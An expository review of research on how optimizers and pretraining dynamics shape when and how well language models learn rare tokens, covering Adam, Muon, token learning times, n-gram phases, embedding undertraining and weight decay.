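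Frequency speeds up learning only when examples of the same class share features, so that progress on one carries over to others. This is probably usual in language models, whose internal representations of different tokens tend to point in similar directions. In an experiment, gradient descent improved predictions of common tokens faster than those of rare ones even when it updated only the last layer of a small language model.

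In one artificial problem with a linear classifier, Adam fitted the rarest classes faster than common ones. We therefore cannot infer from the toy model's behavior under gradient descent that current language models trained with Adam learn tokens in order of frequency, so researchers have had to measure learning times during pretraining.

### How training time grows with the vocabulary

The toy model gives the delay for a single token. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, worked out how these delays affect the total loss. A bigram model predicts the next token from the current one alone. Their model has one weight for each pair of tokens and uses a squared loss instead of cross-entropy, which makes the calculation manageable. They assumed that the token at rank k has a frequency proportional to 1/k^α, where α = 1 is Zipf's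 law and a larger α means frequencies fall off faster.

Under Zipf's law, gradient descent needs about ½·d^(1−ε) steps to reduce the avoidable part of the loss to a fraction ε of its starting value, where d is the vocabulary size. This is because after t steps, it has mostly learned the tokens up to about rank 2t. In a vocabulary of 100,000, the first 316 ranks account for roughly half of the avoidable loss, so removing half takes about 160 steps. Removing 90 percent means reaching rank 31,600, which takes about 16,000 steps.

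The number of steps sign descent needs grows only with the square root of d. For the same vocabulary and a 90 percent reduction, the formula gives about 370 steps. These figures are approximate because the formulas describe the limit of very large vocabularies, and convergence to that limit can be slow under Zipf's law.

Sign descent does not always win:

- With Zipf's law and a modest target, gradient descent can be just as good or better. The advantage of sign descent in the formulas appears once the target is to remove more than half of the avoidable loss.
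- With a faster fall-off (α above 1), the steps that gradient descent needs stop growing with the vocabulary, because a few common tokens account for most of the loss. Sign descent still needs more steps as the vocabulary grows, so gradient descent wins for large vocabularies.

Zipf's law is the worst case for gradient descent in this analysis because the most frequent token is d times as common as the rarest, yet rare tokens still make up much of the data.

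Kunstner and Bach compared their formulas with a bigram model that had a 32,000-token vocabulary and was fitted to OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They found a close but inexact match. The analysis leaves out batches and momentum (the averaging of recent gradients, m in Adam). The bigram model also uses only one token of context, so the step counts do not apply directly to large language models.

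### Other reasons for Adam's advantage

More recent experiments suggest that Adam trains language models better than SGD only partly because it handles rare tokens better.

Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, trained a model with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens, using batches of 64, 256 and 1,024 sequences. SGD with momentum performed about as well as Adam with the smallest batches but worse as the batches grew. In longer runs with batches of 8 and 16 sequences, SGD outperformed Adam on models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The text in these runs had the same kind of long tail as in the other experiments.

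The toy model is consistent with part of this result. For a fixed amount of text, smaller batches mean more steps, so a run with batches of 64 takes 16 times as many steps as one with batches of 1,024. Gradient descent learns rare tokens slowly but does not stop learning them, so extra steps should help. Srećković and colleagues found that the gap between SGD and Adam narrowed with longer training. But this would explain only why SGD catches up, and they conclude that no existing account directly explains why it can overtake Adam.

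There is also evidence that Adam can outperform SGD without any rare tokens. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, trained a GPT-style model on the human genome. Each letter of the DNA sequence was a token, so the vocabulary had only five tokens, with nearly equal frequencies, and Adam still reached a lower loss than SGD. In other settings with a long-tailed vocabulary, the gap almost disappeared. It also changed with the network's design, including its activation function (the simple nonlinear function that a network applies between layers). Across their settings, the comparison shifted in Adam's favour as batches grew, but the batch size at which this happened varied with the data and the network.

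These studies weaken the claim that word frequencies explain the whole difference between the optimizers. They do not contradict Kunstner and colleagues' finding that SGD with large batches is slow on rare tokens, which they observed by measuring the loss separately for each frequency group. Kunstner and colleagues had also said that imbalance was unlikely to be the only cause.

### Muon

Adam treats each weight separately, although most weights in a language model belong to large matrices. Muon, a newer optimizer, works on a whole matrix at once. Any gradient matrix G can be written as a sum

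G = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which each term pairs an input direction v with an output direction u. The directions are orthogonal to each other, and the number s gives the strength of the term. Muon replaces all nonzero strengths with 1, so that each step moves the matrix equally far in every one of these directions. In practice, it applies this to a running sum of gradients and uses a fast approximation.

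Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* that the Muon optimizer helps models learn rare facts. In their model, a matrix stores a fact by linking an input direction, such as one for "the headquarters of the United Nations is in", to an output direction for "New York City". Facts that appear often in the training data contribute strong terms to the gradient, and rare facts contribute weak ones. If the facts use orthogonal directions, Muon removes most of the effect of frequency by setting the strength of every term to 1.

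Adam can favor common facts over rare ones because a single weight can help encode several facts. Suppose a common fact contributes 0.9 to a weight's gradient and a rare one contributes −0.1. The total is 0.8, so both sign descent and Adam move the weight in the direction that suits the common fact. Rescaling the step cannot recover the rare fact's contribution after the two have been added.

Wang and colleagues formalized this for a single matrix with two groups of facts, one common and one rare. They switched off the running averages, which reduces Adam to sign descent. With Muon, the probability of a correct answer is nearly the same for the worst-learned fact as for the best-learned one, for any set of orthogonal directions. Adam's results are as balanced as Muon's if no two facts share a weight, but for some sets of directions in which facts share weights, the probability for the worst-learned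 fact falls towards zero as the number of facts grows.

They also tested the idea by training a 160-million-parameter language model on web text, using Muon for only some of its matrices. They measured the validation losses after 10,000 steps.

| Matrices that Muon trained | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| None (Adam throughout) | 3.92 |
| Attention: query and key | 3.89 |
| Attention: value and output, plus feed-forward layers | 3.59 |
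| All attention and feed-forward matrices | 3.57 |

The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens the model uses at each position. Nearly all of Muon's advantage comes from the value, output and feed-forward matrices, which earlier research found to store associations. This result fits the explanation but does not test it directly, because average loss combines common and rare facts.

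A second experiment did make that distinction. The researchers trained the same type of model to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, whose frequencies in the training data followed a power law. SGD, Adam and Muon all reached nearly perfect accuracy on the people who appeared most often. On those who appeared rarely, SGD did poorly, Adam did better, and Muon did clearly better than Adam and varied less between runs. How often a person appears differs from how often single tokens appear, since a rare person's employer may well have a name made of common tokens.

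It is less clear how general this advantage is. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) used the MNIST variant with barcodes and found that Muon and Adam behaved similarly. Both lowered the loss on common and rare classes, while gradient descent made negligible progress on the rare ones. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) varied the imbalance in a small language model's training data and measured normalized sharpness, which reflects how strongly the loss curves along the optimizer's steps. High sharpness limits the size of useful steps. As imbalance increased, normalized sharpness rose from 1.63 to 2.38 for Adam but only from 1.00 to 1.25 for Muon. Adam's sharpness was already higher on balanced data, so the tail appears to add to Muon's advantage but not to be its only source.

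In the usual implementation of Muon, which Wang and colleagues followed, Adam still trains the input token embeddings and the output layer, which assigns a probability to each token. How Adam treats rare tokens in the output layer therefore still matters for models trained with Muon.

### Where Adam settles for rare tokens

In the preprint *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, Kar (2026) argues that Adam-type methods can also settle on the wrong probability for rare tokens, however long training lasts.

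The output layer adds a score for each token regardless of context. The gradient pushes a rare token's score down slightly at every step in which the token does not occur, and up strongly when it does. SGD adds up these changes, which balance when the model's average probability for the token equals its true frequency.

Adam divides each update by √v, where v is an average of recent squared gradients. When a rare token occurs, v jumps, so Adam divides the update that raises the token's probability by a large number. During the long gap before the token occurs again, v falls, and Adam divides the updates that lower the probability by smaller and smaller numbers. The increases and decreases then balance at a probability below the token's true frequency.

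Kar solved this exactly for RMSProp, which is Adam without the averaging of the gradient, and for a token that appears at regular intervals. The result depends on

κ = (1 − β₂) / (q·B),

where q is the token's true frequency and B is the number of tokens in a batch. The token appears about once every 1/(q·B) steps, and the running average v has a memory of about 1/(1 − β₂) steps, so κ is the length of the gap divided by the length of the memory. For long gaps, the ratio of the model's probability to the true frequency approaches

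κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)).

| κ | Probability as a share of the true frequency |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.03 |

The learning rate does not appear in the formula. A smaller learning rate shrinks the upward and downward steps equally, so it slows the approach to the balance point but does not move that point.

Kar tested the prediction by training a small language model on artificial data with known true probabilities, in batches of 256 tokens. With Adam and β₂ = 0.95, the model gave tokens that appeared less than once in 20 batches a probability of about 7 percent of their true frequency (geometric mean). With β₂ = 0.999, the figure was about 94 percent. With SGD, it was about 80 percent. Kar attributes the SGD shortfall to unfinished training, since SGD does not have Adam's bias.

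The effect was larger than the formula predicts when κ was above 1 and tokens appeared at random intervals, as they do in real text. Adam also matched the true probabilities less well overall than SGD did, both with β₂ = 0.95 and with β₂ = 0.999. The bias on rare tokens had nearly disappeared at β₂ = 0.999, so it cannot explain the whole difference.

The main question is whether the effect matters at the scale of real pretraining. With β₂ = 0.95 and batches of 4,096 tokens, κ exceeds 1 for every token that occurs less than about once in 82,000 tokens (a frequency of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵). In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that follows Zipf's law exactly, more than 90 percent of the tokens are that rare.

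With batches of 4 million tokens, the threshold drops to 1.25 × 10⁻⁸, or one occurrence in 80 million tokens. The rarest token in the same vocabulary is about 66 times more common than that, and the formula gives it more than 99 percent of its true frequency. Some tokens in real vocabularies are rarer than Zipf's law predicts, so a few could still be affected. But this bias is unlikely to matter for most of the tail in large-scale pretraining, and Kar leaves open whether anyone could measure it in large models. Separately, Adam's treatment of rare tokens also shifts their embeddings.

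The bias could matter more in fine-tuning with small batches, if the model still predicts tokens from a full vocabulary. It does not apply to the BERT classifiers in the shortcut studies, because those classifiers predict only a few labels, all of which are common.

### From token frequency to shortcuts

These results explain how a difference in frequency can become an order of learning for the tokens that a model predicts. They do not carry over directly to a classifier that only reads words, but word frequency can still affect learning through the input. In the bigram model of Kunstner and Bach, for instance, the speed of gradient descent depends on the frequency of the current token, from which the model predicts the next one. A similar calculation is possible for a very simple classifier that has one weight for each combination of word and label and adds up the weights of all the words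 in an example. If all weights start at zero and the three labels are equally common, the first gradient for word w and label y is proportional to

n(w) · |p(y|w) − 1/3|,

where n(w) is the number of times the word occurs.

With the invented counts from the earlier LMI example, this gives about 6,700 for "not", 3,300 for "the" and 620 for "nobody", the same order as under LMI. In this classifier, gradient descent would therefore first learn words that are both frequent and associated with a label, much as Du and colleagues describe.

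This only weakly supports their account, because BERT is far more complex than this classifier and researchers usually fine-tune it with Adam or a close variant. Under sign descent, the first step would be equally large for "not", "the" and "nobody", so the order would disappear.

More importantly, the calculation only compares words with each other, and this classifier cannot compare two sentences. Token frequencies therefore do not explain why a model that could compare sentences would rely on "not" instead.

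## The order in which models learn tokens during pretraining

Language models trained with Adam learn frequent tokens earlier, on average, than rare ones. They also learn simple patterns before complex ones, and later in training their predictions stop following some of the rules they learned early. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang et al., 2026) measured when models learn individual tokens.

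### Learning times

The average loss of a language model falls smoothly during training. The model could be improving slowly on every token, or it could be learning different tokens at different times. To find out which, Wang and colleagues tracked each occurrence of a token separately, because the same token can be easy to predict in one sentence and hard in another.

The loss on a token usually stayed level, dropped over a fairly short stretch of training and then levelled off again. They fitted an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, to each token's loss:

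loss(t) ≈ L + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))], where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here t is the training step, L is the loss after the drop and Δ is the size of the drop. The learning time τ is the step at which half the drop has occurred, and λ sets how sudden the drop is. The middle 80 percent of the drop takes about 4.4/λ steps.

The median drop in loss was about 0.8, which means the probability of the correct token rose by a factor of roughly 2.3. A typical token might go from 5 percent to 11 percent. "Learning" a token here means that the model clearly improves at predicting it, though it may still usually guess something else.

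When Wang and colleagues lined up each token's loss curve by learning time, the curves had very similar shapes and differed mainly in when the drop came. The model learned many tokens early and fewer and fewer as training went on, roughly following a power law. This long tail of learning times is distinct from the long tail of word frequencies. Using the typical shape of a drop and the distribution of learning times, the researchers could closely reconstruct how fast the average loss fell, so a smooth average can hide many separate drops.

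The evidence on order within a single run comes mainly from the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. The researchers also used 50 runs of a 290-million-parameter model, on 1 to 35 billion tokens each, to see how much data it took for the loss on a token to drop. They used another 60 runs, of models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each, to see how large a model it took. The results had the same form as those from the single run.

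The timing was also similar in repeat runs with a different random seed, so it depends more on the text than on chance. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, had found the same when they tracked a million tokens in context across five runs of a 124-million-parameter model. A token's loss curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than to 99.93 percent of the other tokens' curves.

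A sigmoid allows only one main change in loss, but real loss curves can have more. Chang and colleagues used a more flexible curve and found that the loss on some tokens fell, rose for a long stretch and sometimes fell again. A model can therefore get worse at predicting a token after that token's learning time.

### Which tokens come late

Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by their frequency in the training data and found that average learning time fell as frequency rose, with only small fluctuations. The gradient explanation predicts this order.

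They also found that models learned tokens later when those tokens needed more context, and the trend continued past 256 tokens of context. They measured the context each token needed as the amount of preceding text the model required to reach 90 percent of its performance with the full text. On average, models learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first, then mathematics, and then question answering, explicit reasoning and code.

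Wang and colleagues suggest that the long tail of learning times arises because a model can predict a token only after learning every pattern the token depends on, so the slowest pattern determines the learning time. Complex patterns in language far outnumber simple ones, but each occurs less often. If the number of patterns grows exponentially with complexity while the frequency of each shrinks exponentially, the result is a power law. On this account, a model can be slow to learn even a very common token in contexts where predicting it requires a rare pattern. The argument shows how a long tail could arise, but the exponential rates are assumed rather than measured in real text.

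### Reweighting the data by learning time

If a model is about to learn certain tokens, showing it more text that contains them might speed up training. Wang and colleagues tested this with a 290-million-parameter model. They trained a reference model and estimated learning times for a billion tokens of candidate training text. Then they scored each piece of text by the share of its tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and sorted the pieces into ten groups by score. Starting from step 2,000, they trained on a mixture with more text from the highest-scoring groups and less from the lowest.

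Validation loss fell 11 percent faster than with the original mixture. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on 5 billion tokens and, after the first 1,000 steps, kept shifting the mixture towards text on which they predicted the largest improvement. This model reached a given validation loss about 12 percent faster.

The results show that learning times are useful for choosing training data. They are weaker evidence that it matters when the data is used, because every comparison was with the original mixture. Text with many tokens due to be learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800 might also have helped at some other point in training. A faster decline in loss also doesn't guarantee a better final model. Wang and colleagues report that training loss on the reweighted data fell faster but was on course to level off at a higher value.

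The researchers tested timing more directly on an artificial task in which a small model had to compute additions, subtractions and multiplications modulo 23. They restarted training from steps 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 of a 400,000-step run. Each time, they moved 10 percentage points of the training mixture from examples the model had learned early to examples from one of 100 groups defined by learning time.

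| Restart step | Groups that helped most | Speedup from examples due next |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 25–30 | 2.32× |
| 200,000 | 50–60 | 3.42× |
| 300,000 | 70–90 | 5.58× |

The most useful examples were always those the reference model had learned around the restart step. Examples from much earlier or later groups helped little and sometimes hurt. The extra examples mainly made learning happen earlier and did not make the individual drops steeper.

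The speedup compares how long two runs take to reach the same target. Ordinary training probably makes slower progress late in the run, which makes a large ratio easier to achieve, so the growing speedups do not mean that late changes to the data are better. None of these experiments concerned shortcuts, so they are not evidence about when to act to prevent one.

The experiment also gives a reason not to drop what the model already knows from the training data. When the researchers gave wrong answers to early-learned examples making up 5 percent of the new training data, the model forgot some of what it had learned. Wrong answers to examples it had not yet learned made almost no difference over the next 10,000 steps.

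### From single tokens to longer patterns

Models also learn statistics in a fairly regular order. A unigram model predicts the next token only from how common each token is. An n-gram model also uses the previous n − 1 tokens, so a bigram model uses one.

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained four models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, and compared their predictions with those of unigram and bigram models throughout training. The predictions of all four first moved towards the unigram predictions, then away from them and closer to the bigram predictions, and finally away from those too.

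During the unigram phase, the loss on rare words can rise above its starting value, as it did for the rarest tokens under SGD. Chang and Bergen observed this rise for "lollipop" in one of their models.

Chang and colleagues extended the comparison to sequences of five tokens. Their models were closest to unigram predictions around step 1,000, then came closest to 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram predictions, in that order. The text the models generated also changed during training:

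| Step | Tokens seen | Typical output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 million | "the", commas and periods (99.8% of tokens) |
| 1,000 | 33 million | common phrases; 86.5% of completions contain "of the first" |
| 10,000 | 330 million | mostly coherent sentences, with some repetition |
| 100,000 | 3.3 billion | sentences that fit the prompt better |
| 1,000,000 | 33 billion | several coherent sentences in a row |

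The first row makes the model's predictions look narrower than they were, because the researchers generated text at a temperature of 0.3, which favors the most likely tokens. At this temperature, if one token is ten times as likely as another, the model chooses it about 2,000 times as often.

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) generated artificial text that had the same token or token-pair frequencies as real text but was otherwise random. They then measured the loss of Pythia models on this text. Pythia is a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and public checkpoints from throughout training.

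The loss on this artificial text reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024 and then fell again. The low point came earlier for text based on single-token frequencies than for text based on pairs. The rise makes sense because a model that has learned longer patterns predicts them, and the artificial text has none. Belrose and colleagues think the second fall came from a new ability to adapt to the text in the current sequence. In later checkpoints of the largest model, the loss fell from the beginning of a sequence to its end, so the model was apparently learning the statistics of the artificial text within the sequence.

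The order is not specific to transformers, the network design behind most language models. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 checkpoints of transformer, Mamba and RWKV models with up to 12 billion parameters. In all the models, predictions came to resemble those based on longer and longer n-grams. They also became less like those based on shorter n-grams, especially in larger models.

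The step counts from these studies are hard to compare. Chang and colleagues used about 33,000 tokens per step, while Michaelov and colleagues used about 524,000, 16 times as many, for the models they trained themselves. The studies also use different measures, and a model can have its lowest loss on artificial unigram text at one step but correlate best with unigram predictions at another. The studies agree on the order of learning and that the unigram phase is short compared with the whole of pretraining.

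A model comes closest to relying on the most frequent words during the unigram phase of pretraining, when it predicts from word frequencies alone. BERT had left this phase long before anyone fine-tuned it on MNLI, so if the fine-tuned model relies on "not", the reason is not that pretraining ended during the unigram phase.

### An early rule that makes the model worse than chance

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) describe a simple rule that Pythia models learn early and later override. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs once. Choosing between the two names at random would give 50 percent accuracy.

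Before training, the models scored close to this. The 160-million-parameter model did worst at step 2,000, when it chose correctly 31.7 percent of the time. The 410-million-parameter model also did worst at step 2,000, and the 1-billion-parameter model did worst at step 1,000. All three later became nearly perfect. Nine more runs of the smallest model, which varied the random seed, the data order or the starting weights, all showed the same dip, with an average low of 27.7 percent.

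The problem was not visible in average loss. In the smallest model, average loss fell at every checkpoint examined around the dip, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

Dahiya and Blondin traced the wrong answers to a group of attention heads, components that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. These heads copied the repeated name and raised its score as the next word. When the researchers replaced what the heads passed to the final position with an average from sentences without a repeated name, the models' preference shifted towards the correct name. In another test, they changed only the information the heads received from the first mention of the repeated name, so that it carried the other name. The heads then raised the other name's score instead, which is good evidence that they were copying.

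In the fully trained model, another attention head lowers the score of the repeated name. At step 2,000 it barely did so, and directed less than 1 percent of its attention to the name's second mention. By step 3,000, that share had risen to 85 percent. The researchers also copied this head's final weights into the step-2,000 model, which raised the correct name from about half as likely as the repeated one to about 2.3 times as likely. In the fully trained model, it was about 44 times as likely, so other changes mattered as well.

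At step 2,000, disrupting the model's internal representation at the second mention of "John" improved its answers, but at the end of training the same change ruined them. The fully trained model relies on the information at that position to identify which name to avoid, so it did not simply discard what it had learned early.

The model overcame the copying rule without intervention, but other early rules may not disappear on their own. Pretraining text contains many sentences in which copying a name gives the wrong continuation, whereas a fine-tuning set may contain few examples that contradict a shortcut. Token frequency does not explain the dip, because the names had roughly equal roles in the test, each serving both as the repeated name and as the correct one. Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying develops first. Their detailed account comes from three fairly small models, although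 they found related reversals in GPT-2 and OLMo models.

### Memorizing common tokens and copying rare ones

Early learning can also slow later learning. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, studied this in small transformers trained on artificial data. The model sees pairs of tokens, then the first token of one pair, and has to supply the second.

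A model can predict the token after "Alan" in two ways. If "Turing" usually follows "Alan" in the training data, the model can memorize the pair and answer without reading the rest of the context. It can also find an earlier "Alan" in the current sequence and copy the token that followed it. Memorizing works only for common tokens with a usual partner. The researchers gave rare tokens a new internal representation in every batch, so that the model could not memorize them and had to copy.

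The model learned to memorize first, and this slowed its learning to copy. Once memorized pairs give the right answer, their loss is close to zero and they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Only the remaining examples still push the model towards copying. Musat and colleagues proved that memorizing multiplies the gradient for copying by approximately

r + (1 − r) · v,

where r is the share of examples with rare tokens, and v is the share of common-token examples in which the usual partner is wrong. If both are 10 percent, the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19, so the gradient for copying is about a fifth of what it would be without memorization. If half the examples have rare tokens, the factor rises to 0.55.

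More rare tokens help the model learn to copy sooner, and so does repetition within a text. If the relevant pair occurs b times in a long sequence, the gradient for copying is about b times as large.

In this model, memorizing delays copying but doesn't prevent it, as long as some examples still require copying. The size of the delay in real language models is uncertain. The formula assumes that the model has fully memorized the common pairs and that the vocabulary is large, and the proof is for gradient descent. Adam could shorten the delay because it largely cancels a uniform reduction in the gradient.

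The result does not conflict with the early copying in Pythia, because the two studies compare copying with different behaviors. Pythia learned to copy a name before it learned a more selective rule for when not to copy it, while the model in the artificial task learned to copy from the context after memorizing fixed pairs.

### Separating rarity from other causes

A rare token often appears in unusual contexts, and short sequences of tokens rarely predict it well. When a model learns such a token late, any of these three properties could be the reason. Wang and colleagues found separate trends for frequency and context length, but these trends do not show how much each property contributes.

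Chang and Bergen examined how several factors affect when language models learn 611 words that children commonly learn early. They counted a word as learned when its average loss had fallen halfway from random guessing to the lowest level the model reached. Frequency alone explained 91 to 94 percent of the variation in when models learned the words, compared with about 1 percent for children. Adding sentence length, word length, concreteness and part of speech raised this to only 92 to 95 percent. After accounting for the other factors, three of the four models still learned words later if they occurred in longer sequences. Surprisingly, all four learned longer words earlier, perhaps because short words tend to have more meanings.

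These figures probably overstate the role of frequency in learning to use a word. One of the models counted as having learned "for" once it gave the word a probability of about 1 in 800. "For" is more common than that in ordinary English, so a model could pass this test by learning how common the word is, without using the context. To pass the test for "lollipop", it had to learn something about where the word occurs. Most of the effects kept their direction when Chang and Bergen changed the threshold, but their averages over as many as 512 occurrences of each word hide differences between contexts.

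Chang and colleagues later studied individual occurrences of tokens. Models still learned frequent tokens earlier, and they learned tokens that were more predictable from the few preceding tokens even earlier. Shorter and more common contexts were also associated with faster learning, regardless of the token being predicted, but this effect was marginal.

Michaelov and colleagues found that a word's frequency, its n-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to its context together explained up to 98 percent of the variation in the probabilities that models gave to words. But similarity in meaning can overlap with frequency. One of their similarity measures correlated with frequency at 0.67 to 0.69, while another, based on word representations from Wikipedia, correlated at only about 0.35. The choice of measure can therefore affect how much of an effect is attributed to meaning and how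 much to frequency.

Wang and colleagues' arithmetic task avoids part of this problem because they controlled how common each kind of example was. In one version, expressions of ten different lengths were equally common, and the answer was always one of the same 23 tokens. The model still learned the shortest expressions first and the longest last. Frequency could still have played some part, since there are fewer short expressions and each one probably recurred more often. But rare answer tokens cannot explain this order. If a model learns a token late because the token depends on a complicated pattern, more examples of that token in easy contexts may not help.

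## How well trained models handle rare tokens

Models learn rare tokens late, on average, but may still handle them well by the end of training. Du and colleagues claimed that models learn the tail poorly, but did not measure this. If the tail is defined by raw token frequency, the claim is partly right. Models' internal representations of very rare tokens appear undertrained, and models predict rare tokens less accurately than common ones, although even a perfect model would show some of that gap. However, models can copy fairly rare words from a text almost without error. How a model represents a fact also depends more on how often the fact's terms occur together than on how common each term is.

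### Few updates for rare embeddings

A language model stores a vector for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's embedding, and looks it up when it reads the token. In most steps, a rare token's embedding gets no gradient at all, because the token is not in the batch. (Models that reuse the same vectors in their output layer are an exception, since the loss at every position then depends on all of them.)

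Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, used this to limit how much gradient a rare token can receive. Suppose we square the length of the gradient for one token's embedding at each step and add up the squares over t steps. With SGD, the expected total is at most

t · f · n · G²,

where f is the token's frequency, n is the number of tokens in a batch and G is an upper limit on the length of the gradient. A token that is half as common has half the limit.

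They estimated frequencies from WikiText-103, which has about 120 million tokens with the Llama 3 tokenizer. A token that occurs there once would, at the same frequency, occur about 1,660 times in 200 billion tokens of training text. Training on that much text takes 12.2 million steps at 16,384 tokens per batch, so the token's embedding would get a gradient in about one step out of 7,400. A token that occurs a million times in WikiText-103 would be in practically every batch.

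Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that the rare token's gradient signal is five orders of magnitude smaller than the common token's, but their inequality supports a gap of only about three. Although the two frequencies differ by a factor of a million, each step counts only once for the common token in the inequality, and that token appears about 136 times in a typical batch. With the paper's numbers, the rare token gets at most about 0.14 percent of the common token's signal. The true gap could be larger, but five orders of magnitude would require an extra assumption about how the gradient grows when a token appears many times in one batch.

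The bound also doesn't show how many updates an embedding needs, or how far each update moves it. Adam rescales gradients, so a weak signal doesn't necessarily lead to small steps.

Some tokens may get hardly any training. Nearly half of the 128,256 tokens in the Llama 3 vocabulary never occur in WikiText-103. Many of them probably occur in code or other languages, which a broader training set would include. But if a token never occurs in the training text, its input embedding keeps its random starting direction.

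Jaiswal and colleagues also examined the embeddings of a Llama-style model with 1 billion parameters. Rare tokens had embeddings that were shorter and varied more in length than those of common tokens. As training continued, the embeddings of common tokens grew while those of rare tokens shrank. The researchers take this as evidence that rare tokens are undertrained, but length is an indirect measure, and a standard part of training could shrink rare tokens' embeddings by itself.

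### The effect of weight decay

Weight decay shrinks a model's weights by a small fraction at every step, which helps keep training stable. If it is applied to embeddings, a rare token's embedding keeps shrinking during the long gaps between its gradients. With a learning rate of 0.0006 and a weight decay of 0.1, AdamW (the usual version of Adam with weight decay) shrinks each weight by 0.006 percent per step. Over a gap of 7,400 steps, an embedding would lose about 36 percent of its length.

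In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) measured how weight decay affects predictions. They trained models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews. They then compared the usual average loss with a balanced average that counts each distinct token once, which gives rare tokens much more influence.

| Weight decay | Usual average loss | Balanced average loss |
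|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 |

At a weight decay of 1.0, the balanced loss was about two and a half times as high as without weight decay, while the usual average loss rose by a third. At 0.1, a common setting, the balanced loss rose by only 6 percent. These losses were measured on the training text, which the models had nearly memorized (a loss of 0.05 corresponds to a probability of 95 percent for the correct token). The experiment shows that strong weight decay makes rare tokens harder to memorize, but it did not measure how much weight decay harms predictions on new text.

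### Adding more embeddings per token

Jaiswal and colleagues propose a design, also called TIDE, that gives each token several extra embeddings in separate tables. At every layer, a small component called a router mixes the token's extra embeddings and adds the result to the model's internal state. The router can also put weight on an empty slot, which adds nothing.

The TIDE paper compares a 1-billion-parameter baseline with a TIDE version that has eight extra tables, both trained on 200 billion tokens. It sorts tokens by frequency into ten equally large groups. On the rarest group, TIDE lowered validation loss by 0.70, or 9 percent, which roughly doubles the probability of the correct token. On the most common group, it lowered the loss by 0.07. The loss on the rarest group was still about 7.1, which corresponds to a probability of less than one in a thousand.

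More gradient alone doesn't explain why rare tokens gain more from K extra tables. The researchers attribute the gain to each token getting K times as much gradient. But the extra embeddings still get a gradient only when the token is in the batch, and common tokens get the same K-fold increase, so the ratio between the gradients of rare and common tokens stays the same.

The model's larger size may explain part of this result. Based on the storage the paper reports, eight tables add about 2.1 billion parameters to a 1-billion-parameter model, although the model uses only a few of their rows for each token. But the model also uses the tables more for rare tokens. In the last layer, the router put 53 percent of its weight on the empty slot rather than the tables for the rarest group of tokens, compared with 89 percent for the most common group.

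A version of TIDE with 24 tables raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 61.4 to 63.7 percent. TIDE also helped the model represent similar tokens differently. In the baseline, words such as "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen" had nearly the same internal representation through most layers when they appeared in the same sentence. The same was true of "their" and "there", which are both common, so rarity cannot be the only cause.

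### When low confidence is correct

The extra tables change how a model processes an input token, which is separate from how well it predicts that token. A low probability is sometimes the right prediction.

In *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models*, Parashar, Chagi and colleagues (2026) studied LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. Such models learn to fill in masked tokens, with anywhere from a few to all of the tokens masked. The researchers masked tokens in texts containing worked solutions to mathematical problems and recorded LLaDA's confidence, the probability it gave to the correct token.

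| Occurrences of the token | Average confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 0.68 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.84 |
| More than 100,000 | 0.88 |

The frequencies come from data used for later training, not from the pretraining text. The rarest group includes "hit", a common English word that seldom appears in mathematical solutions. The word probably appeared often in LLaDA's pretraining text, so the model's low confidence may have little to do with a lack of examples.

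A perfect model could also be less confident on rare words. Suppose "the" follows a certain phrase half of the time, and each of 50 surnames follows it 1 percent of the time. A perfect model gives "the" a probability of 0.5 and each surname 0.01. Its confidence in the correct word is 50 times lower when that word is a surname, even though it has nothing left to learn. It would be neglecting the surnames only if it gave each one a probability below 0.01. Testing for neglect therefore requires comparing the model's probabilities with the true ones, as Kar did with artificial data.

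LLaDA's results suggest that missing information explains much of the gap between rare and common tokens. When most of the surrounding text was visible, the model recovered even rare tokens fairly easily. Once more than about half of the text was masked, its confidence fell for all tokens, and it fell most for rare ones. A model that had never learned the rare tokens would gain little from more context. These results don't show that LLaDA's probabilities were correct, because it may not use context as well as it could for rare tokens.

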